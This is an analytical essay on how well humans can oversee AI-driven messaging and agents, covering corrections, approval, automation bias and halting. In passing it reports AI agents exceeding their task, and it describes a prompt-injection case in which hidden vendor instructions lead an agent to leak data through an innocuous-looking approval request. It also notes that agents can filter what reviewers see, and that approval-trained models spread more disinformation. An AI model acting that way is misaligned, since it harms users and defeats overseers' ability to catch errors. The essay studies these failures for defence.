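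Having people and software work together does not always help. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of notes revised jointly by people and an AI system were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. The jointly revised notes also took longer to reach a verdict.

Deleting a post is more drastic than adding a note to it, but delay still makes deletion less effective. Truong and colleagues simulated the spread of illegal posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removing posts after an average of less than nine hours cut views by at least 95%, compared with only about 60% when removal took an average of a day. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumes that removal leaves no copies behind.

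### Clicks come in long before opinions

Operators also need to know what their messages are doing to people, and here too the software gets its answer first. To compare two versions of a message, by a standard approximation, each version needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

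| Difference to detect | People needed for each version |
|---|---|
| Click rate of 2% against 3% | About 3,800 |
| Support of 50% against 55% | About 1,600 |
| Support of 50% against 51% | About 39,000 |

All three comparisons use the same formula, but detecting the one-point change in opinion takes ten times as many people as detecting the one-point change in clicks. When opinion is evenly split, chance differences between two groups are much larger than for a rare event like a click, and they easily hide a small effect. An ordinary survey can detect a five-point change in opinion, but a one-point change, which could decide a close election, is much harder to detect.

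The imaginary campaign gets four million views a day, so it could collect the 7,600 views it needs for the click test in under three minutes. But surveying 78,000 people might take two weeks. Interviewing the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, perhaps to 14,000 per group if their first answers strongly predicted their second (a correlation of 0.8). The operator would still need to keep an unexposed group for comparison and wait for any effect to appear.

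If the software adjusted the campaign every three minutes, it would make 6,720 adjustments in those two weeks. The survey would then measure the effect of messages that the campaign might no longer be sending.

### What goes wrong when software optimises clicks

Suppose the city health department's software tries a third message on older residents, "What your doctor won't tell you about the flu vaccine". Of every 10,000 people who see it, 600 click and 60 book a vaccination. The message about free vaccination at the pharmacy gets 400 clicks and 120 bookings. A bandit algorithm that counts clicks would give the new message nearly all showings and halve bookings. It would also fail to detect anyone the message had discouraged from getting vaccinated.

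The software in this example works correctly, since it was told to find the message with the most clicks. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. Testing more versions can make the problem worse, because the most-clicked message among a thousand is more likely to have drawn its clicks through something the operator didn't want, such as fear or a false promise. The department could count bookings instead, but there is no similar record of people's trust in a government.

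*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens to language models trained to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, compared two versions of each message and chose one. The researchers then trained the two models on the winning versions. In one variant, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts about each message.

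After training with text feedback, both models won more often against their untrained versions in all three tasks. Qwen's social media posts, for example, won 57.5% of the comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. A third language model then checked the messages for various harms.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
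| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Election messages with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful, yet the problems increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more popular and less false, so seeking approval doesn't always make messages worse. But an operator watching only the win rate would have seen it improve for both models and could not have told which one was producing more falsehoods.

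The audience in this experiment was simulated, which is a weakness. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests that the gains in persuasion partly carry over to people, but it doesn't show that real audiences would reward disinformation.

A reviewer could detect a rise like Qwen's by checking the accuracy of about 500 posts from before training and 500 from after. This would take about eight hours at 30 seconds a post, and several times as long if the reviewer looked up the facts. An operator could do this every week, but it takes too long to do every three minutes.

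### Why withdrawing a message does not undo its effect

An operator who finds a harmful message can delete it, but other people may already have repeated the claim. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful community notes on X and searched for them on Bluesky, a rival network. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 matches. In 438 of those matches, the Bluesky post appeared after X had displayed a correction. The researchers didn't trace whether people had copied the claims from X or picked them up from a common source, and they looked at only a few weeks of English text. Either way, a correction attached to one post didn't reach people who saw the claim only in another.

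Reusing notes from X on Bluesky could speed up correction. Of the Bluesky posts published before a helpful note existed, 64.2% could have received one sooner after publication than the original X post did. But when software matched notes to new Bluesky posts automatically, only 72.6% of its matches were correct, and the rest would have put notes on the wrong posts.

Reposts on the same platform are easier to limit. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains of reposts than comparable posts that had grown by a similar amount. This is consistent with corrections having more influence on people who see a post through a chain of reposts than on those who get it directly from its author. An account's own followers may therefore be the hardest to reach with a correction, and a campaign persona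 that has spent months winning a community's trust has many followers.

Readers who see and understand a correction may still rely on the original claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read in a news report that a company polluted the water supply, then read in a later passage that there is no evidence against the company. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility.

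Corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. *You don't have to tell a story!* found that a corrected claim had only a small effect on people's reasoning, but that the correction became less effective after a delay, probably because people forgot it. Corrected claims don't always continue to influence people. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence of such influence from three experiments in which people formed an impression of a man from statements about him, one of which the researchers sometimes retracted.

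Warnings have similar limits. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to taking a bribe or, in the third experiment, of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some viewers first saw a warning that this particular video was fake. After watching, viewers said whether the person was guilty and explained why.

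| Judged the person guilty because of the fake video | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers with no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Viewers who saw the specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

(In Experiment 2 the last row also includes people who saw only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

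The warning greatly reduced the video's influence, yet about half of those who knew the video was fake still relied on it. When sound effects hid the confession, only 10% to 12% of viewers judged the official guilty from the video. The researchers acknowledge that their framing of the task may explain part of the result. The stories were fictional, and some viewers may have treated the confession as a clue. The warning also came before the video, so the experiments do not directly test the effect of an operator retracting something people have already seen.

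*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested why retractions fall short. One explanation is that people remember the claim but fail to recall the retraction when they need it. Another is that they build a mental picture of what happened and never fully revise it, especially if removing the claim would leave a gap in the story. The researchers gave 435 people a version of the water report in which the claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. They asked about the event after the claim and again after the retraction to find out what picture people had formed.

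The results mostly supported the second explanation. Claims and retractions both had more influence when they came from credible sources, largely because of how people had pictured the event. But this happened only when people knew how credible the source was before they read the statement. Learning it afterwards did not change how much they continued to believe the claim.

This is a problem for an operator that uses fake personas. A persona that people trust makes a claim more convincing. The operator could later admit that the persona was invented, but the experiment, although it did not involve fake accounts, suggests that readers who had already accepted the claim might not revise their beliefs.

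## What can a person who approves each message catch?

Corrections arrive late and undo only part of a message's effect, so an operator has good reason to stop a harmful message before anyone outside sees it. A person who approves each message can do that when the fault is visible in the text. Approval works much less well when the harm comes from many messages together, from who receives them or from the conversation that follows. In experiments, people also let through a fair number of visible faults in what a machine proposes.

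### What approval does well

A city health department employee who reads every message can catch a wrong clinic address, an insulting joke or a claim that the flu vaccine prevents colds. She can also check the text against a list of things the department may not say, and hold back a message that would break the law by naming a patient. None of this requires her to predict how anyone will react. Similarly, a manager at the Internet Research Agency who wanted the Houston rally to be peaceful could have deleted the line about firearms.

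Approval also settles who is responsible for a message, because it is known who accepted the text and when. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), a paper on military AI, lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions as four reasons for wanting human judgement over weapons. But approval can provide responsibility without safety, because a reviewer who approves 900 messages a day is responsible for all of them, including the ones she barely read.

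### Acceptable messages that add up to harm

The most direct evidence on what approval misses comes from AI agents that do office work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

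A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, from the request itself. To recognise a cumulative violation, the reviewer must connect the request with earlier steps.

In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each had to approve or deny 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each of the four groups of 20 saw a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
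|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals further, since the plausible range for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance.

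Reviewers with the full log approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations and 10 of 40 local ones, even though the local violations were visible. Stating the consequence reduced these figures to 22 and 7. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with or without it.

An influence campaign can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the health department's software tells residents whenever a clinic runs out of vaccine for the day. Each message is true and useful, but after forty in a week, many residents may conclude that the whole city has run out and stop looking for an appointment. A reviewer who checked every message against the clinics' records would have found no error.

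Harm can also come from who receives a message. "One dose a year is enough" is correct for older residents, but some young children need two doses in their first year of flu vaccination. If the software sent this message to more parents because parents clicked on it, the text would be wrong for some of them even though it hadn't changed since it was approved. Approval also doesn't fix how many people see a message, since a bandit algorithm may show one approved message far more often than another.

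Live conversation is harder to review because each reply depends on what a stranger has just written. A reviewer who approved only the opening comment would miss the extra extremism that Olejnik's personas showed when they argued back. Approving every reply would catch more of it, but the reviewer would need to read the whole thread each time while the other person waited.

In message-level approval, a reviewer decides whether a single text may go out, while in campaign-level approval the reviewer decides whether a set of messages may go to certain people, in a certain quantity and for a certain time. Alongside a new message about the eastern clinic, a campaign-level reviewer would see that it was the fortieth shortage message of the week and that most people in the district had already received five. The software could easily supply those figures, since it logs its own output.

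The system that Hossain and colleagues built records where each file came from and compares that history with an explicit instruction. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A similar system could not as easily show a reviewer the effect of a campaign, because there is no comparable record of how forty messages together affect a reader, and "do not alarm people" is much harder to check than "summary totals only". A reviewer who approves whole campaigns sees more of the output but still has to guess how the audience will interpret it.

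### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit shows what checking by hand can and can't do. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, the forum whose threads Olejnik used. They wanted to know how well a language model could persuade people who didn't know they were talking to one. Members of the forum give a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, which gave the researchers a way to measure persuasion.

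The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The experiment compared three ways of writing them. In the generic version, the model received only the post. In the personalised version, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history. In the third, they used a model trained on comments that had already won deltas in the forum.

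The accounts also invented identities to suit their arguments. The forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators that they had not written any of the comments but had checked each one themselves to make sure it was not harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but said the subject was important enough to justify the study. In their draft paper, they reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as comments by people.

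The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

Spread over about four months, 1,700 comments come to roughly 14 a day. A small team could read that many with care, so lack of time does not explain what went wrong. The checking may well have kept out threats, slurs or dangerous advice. But the reviewer also let through a comment written in the voice of an invented rape victim, though the claim was plain from that comment alone.

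The reviewers belonged to the team that had designed the deception, and they evidently did not consider it harmful for a comment to claim falsely that its writer was a victim. People who approve messages apply their own standards, so if an operator wants to deceive people, approval may mainly improve the deception.

Other objections concerned things a reviewer could not have seen in any single comment. The members had not agreed to take part, software had profiled some of them from their old posts, and for months they had argued in good faith with machines. Someone deciding whether to approve the whole campaign could have considered all of this before the first comment was posted.

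### How readily people accept a machine's suggestion

Even a reviewer with good standards may fail to apply them when software recommends an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it, and some of the largest experiments on it come from national security research.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed AI system or human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

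People changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who were more confident in the task switched less often. After AI advice, those who had got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show how often people accepted bad advice.

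*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a person could check the answer against a guide. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

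This result is encouraging for training reviewers, but it doesn't prove that training works. Cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random, the two surveys took place three years apart, and cadets may differ from other students in ways the researchers didn't measure. Both groups also rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, so training people to be more suspicious wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. People in the study could check a wing against a picture, but a reviewer in an influence campaign would have no such guide and would have to judge how a post might affect a tense neighbourhood.

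Better software may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that included real test scores, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI help or recommendations that were 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system.

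He explains this with a simple model. A reviewer can accept the software's judgement for nothing, or pay a cost C to check and be certain of the right answer, which is worth 1. If p is the chance that a candidate is good, given what the software recommends, checking pays only when

C ≤ p ≤ 1 − C

The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer. Suppose C, the burden of checking relative to the harm of a wrong decision, is 0.1. If a recommendation makes the reviewer 80% sure, it is worth checking, and her final decision will be right. If a more precise recommendation makes her 95% sure, it isn't worth checking, and one such decision in twenty will be wrong. Under these assumptions, more precise software can lead to worse decisions.

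The measured effect on accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published regression that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker system's advantage was statistically significant only when the scoring also counted people's confidence. Collins doubts it would replicate, because the instructions described the two systems in several different ways at once and the result only just reached significance. He finds the effect on time and effort more believable.

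He also points out that the better system would have scored 85% if the recruiters had left it alone, so in this task people made its decisions worse. This is a reason to remove the reviewer when software can predict a known answer, such as a test score. It applies less easily to influence campaigns, where there is no known answer about whether a message will do harm, and where someone has to be accountable for the message either way.

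The model does suggest why approving messages is hard to do well. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer is 99.9% sure that the next one is fine before she reads it. Checking it is worthwhile only if the effort matters to her less than a thousandth as much as making the right decision. An operator could change that by making a missed harmful message count far more against her than a harmless one held back. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people alert but did not test the idea. The recruiters in his study could already earn up to $20 extra for accuracy, and those with the better system still made less effort.

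### When approving becomes a habit

The recruiters worked for about an hour, but people who supervise AI agents may face approval requests all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities it requires. The reviewer has to follow the agent's plan and recent actions and judge each new step as an expert would, while the agent does most of the work that would maintain her expertise. After enough prompts she stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this problem as a core weakness of approval systems.

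Approval commonly fails in two ways: users turn it off, or the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the study used only reports of problems, it can't show how often approval succeeds.

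Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task. Users had approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. These users saw fewer prompts for such actions than people using the other designs, so tiredness is not an obvious explanation for why they said yes more often. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel safer.

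A habit of approving matters more if the software learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A campaign system that treated every approved message as a good example would reproduce the faults a tired reviewer had stopped noticing. The study also recommends letting people rule out an entire approach instead of denying one action at a time. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected a frightening message about flu would have to reject each variation of it too.

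Mitchell and colleagues propose making reviewers pause to think, training them to recognize signs of fatigue, and rotating them between jobs. These ideas are reasonable, but the paper argues for them without testing them. The best evidence for slowing down is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which reviewers with the fullest display took about twice as long as those with the shortest and approved fewer than half as many harmful requests. Those reviewers also had more information, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra time. An operator could also test its reviewers by mixing in known harmful messages and counting how many they catch.

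### Has the agent already made the decision?

Davidovic asks who chose the material a reviewer sees, which is a separate question from how well the reviewer judges it, the topic so far. She writes about the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and in particular about AI agents that combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture for a commander. She accepts that it's unclear how far armies have got with these agents, but gives evidence that they are investing in them.

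Such an agent decides which sensors to consult and when to ask a person. It interprets conflicting reports, breaks a commander's order into smaller goals, and changes its plan based on what it remembers. These abilities make it useful, but she argues that they also mean the agent makes choices that people used to make.

Her argument starts from the minimum standard that human judgement over weapons should be a key part of the explanation of why an outcome happened. Why a target was hit depends mainly on the intentions behind the mission and the data about possible targets. If an agent has interpreted the intentions and selected the data, the commander's final approval is "little more than window-dressing", she writes, because it explains little of the outcome.

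She uses a comparison to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the mistake happens mainly because the officer left out the video.

Another objection is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and revises them from memory can end up too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. She also argues that the agent handles too much too quickly for people to watch it as it works, so they would need another AI system to watch it, and that system would have to interpret things too. She thinks banning these agents is unrealistic. She recommends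 relying less on human approval, testing the agents more thoroughly and building in some rules that no language model interprets.

The argument is persuasive about how much a selection can decide, but it may also imply that a general's decisions are empty because an analyst wrote the briefing. Few people would accept that, and commanders have always relied on staff who choose what to show them. The difference is that the analyst is a person who can explain the choice and take responsibility for it. A reviewer's decisions can also partly explain what goes out, as they clearly do when she rejects a third of what she sees for reasons of her own.

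The office-work experiment supports one part of the argument and weakens another. As Davidovic would expect, what reviewers saw made a large difference to what they approved. But they made much better decisions with fuller displays, which came from a record of the agent's actions that did not depend on the agent's own account. An agent's selection of what to show is most dangerous when the reviewer has no other source.

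Reports about Lavender, a system Israel's army used in Gaza, raise the same question about real strikes. In April 2024, the news site +972 Magazine quoted intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person the system had marked before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

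Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to accept. If the officers' account is right, the check could confirm little beyond one visible fact, like a reviewer's scan of a post for banned words. If the army's account is right, the checks were real and the comparison doesn't hold. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important decision when they set the level of certainty, before any case reached an analyst. The equivalent in an information campaign would be approving the campaign rather than its messages.

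Someone who approves a post sees exactly what readers will see, whereas a commander who approves a target sees only evidence about it. The agent therefore can't hide a false claim that is in the text from the reviewer. But it can decide which 10 of 500 drafts to show her, who will receive the ones she accepts, and which reactions to include in its report on how the last batch did. If all ten drafts appeal to fear, she can choose the mildest but never learns that a hopeful one existed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit reviewers in a similar way, with harmless-looking summaries that take advantage of automation bias.

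An operator can return some of this judgement to the reviewer by letting her draw her own random sample of rejected drafts, read some of the audience's replies in full, and see the recipient list in a log that the agent can't edit. Each of these checks takes time away from approving messages.

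## What can a supervisor who can halt the system achieve?

An operator that publishes too many messages for anyone to approve each one can let the system run by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it. Stopping it prevents all later messages, perhaps many thousands, but does nothing about those already published. A supervisor therefore achieves more the sooner she acts.

A supervisor can stop an error from spreading only if she has a signal that something is wrong, enough understanding to judge it, the authority to act, and a halt that works in time. Suppose a city health department's software starts sending residents to a clinic that has closed. Complaints could alert the supervisor. She must then find out that the clinic has closed, be free to stop the campaign without waiting for her director, and have a control that also stops messages already in the queue.

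### How long can a person keep watching?

Radar operators in the Second World War performed worse the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline in the laboratory with a two-hour task, in which volunteers watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. They were clearly missing more double steps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

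The decline can start sooner. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that later experiments found it after as little as five minutes, depending on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An operator would do better to relieve its supervisors every half hour than to remind them how important the job is.

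Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Tired observers may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may want to be surer before they report one. They may also look away or think about something else, and Klein and Feltmate say this is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent arguments that much of the decline comes from reluctance to report. If that is right, an operator could help by treating a short pause as routine, so that a supervisor with a slight doubt doesn't feel she has to justify stopping everything.

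Problems are harder to catch when they are rare. In a 1960s experiment, people searched rows of six disks for one that was slightly larger, and the share of rows containing such a target varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people were less likely to report one, whether or not it was there. Harmful messages in the imaginary campaign, at one in 1,000, would be 20 times rarer than the rarest targets in that experiment. The comparison is rough because a post stays on the screen and may be more interesting than a disk, but also takes longer to judge.

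### How many accounts can one person supervise?

The most optimistic evidence comes from studies of robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers people who each commanded a large group of ground and air vehicles at US Army urban training sites, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, yet they completed their missions. IEEE Spectrum reports that they were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding exercise with more than 100 vehicles, so the overloads must have been brief.

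The commanders managed this by leaving the steering of individual vehicles to software. Oregon State University, where Adams works, says a commander picked a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments while the software did the rest. The team designed its system for one person to command up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), though its whole fleet for the final exercise was 183.

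A campaign supervisor could work in the same way, for example by pausing every account that writes about the eastern clinic. But the results cover workload and completed missions. They don't show whether a commander would have noticed one vehicle out of 100 quietly doing the wrong thing, and noticing one bad account among 1,000 is a large part of a campaign supervisor's job.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that these agents already work too fast and produce too much for the responsible person to oversee. It adds that oversight falls furthest behind on tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. Persuasive writing is one such task. The paper also warns that a second AI system monitoring the first would have the same weaknesses.

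### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which puts the crew on the loop. Hawley (2017) worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he explains that defence against ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for people to take part in each step, so the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

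In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the battery's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the aircrew couldn't see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

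The crew had the authority to hold fire, and doing so would probably have been enough, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But they did not know enough to doubt what they saw. They had no wide view of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery was missing the codes for a second identification check. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The computer's classification was also wrong, partly because its definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.

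Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave them time to check again. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

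In this case the officer had a working halt in place and released it by accident. Hawley thinks he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He too lacked understanding, though of the system rather than of what was in the sky. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

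Patriot's errors look much rarer when counted per sortie than per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were mistakes. When real threats are scarce, even a very low error rate per sortie can mean that a large share of engagements are mistakes.

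A campaign supervisor would have the same problem with false alarms. Suppose software checks 20,000 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. The supervisor would get 18 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would justify a halt. After a week, she might reasonably start to ignore them.

After the second incident the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's approval. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Fortunately, no more missiles arrived. The Defense Science Board instead recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions. But that requires crews who can use it, and an Army general had already asked Hawley's laboratory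 how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On 1 August 2012 the software malfunctioned and cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

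Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the switch activated the old code on that server. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that stopped the orders once the customer had enough shares, so the server kept sending them.

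In about 45 minutes, a fault at Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

From about 8:01 that morning, well before the losses began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display that limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

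The staff who responded did not understand the fault and could not quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then started running the old code as well. Authority was also unclear, because Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident or deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

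Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would automatically halt further orders in time, although one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. Such a limit would have worked even if nobody had read the e-mails or understood the fault. The SEC notes that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. Such a check takes less effort than any form of live supervision.

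### Why an influence campaign is harder to supervise

Knight's staff could, in principle, count every share the firm held, and the loss of an aircraft is just as obvious. The supervisor of an influence campaign cannot count the beliefs it has changed, so she may never get the signal, one of the four things she needs. Some failures are obvious enough for her to notice anyway, such as the antisemitic posts that xAI's chatbot Grok published in July 2025. But a campaign that slowly made older residents distrust their doctors could have excellent click rates and no complaints, and its supervisor would see no reason to stop it.

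A halt also achieves less in an information campaign than it did in Knight's trading. Once Knight disconnected its software, it could resolve the problem by selling the unwanted shares, though at a terrible price. Halting a campaign stops new messages, but the correction delay continues for as long as people keep passing on the old ones.

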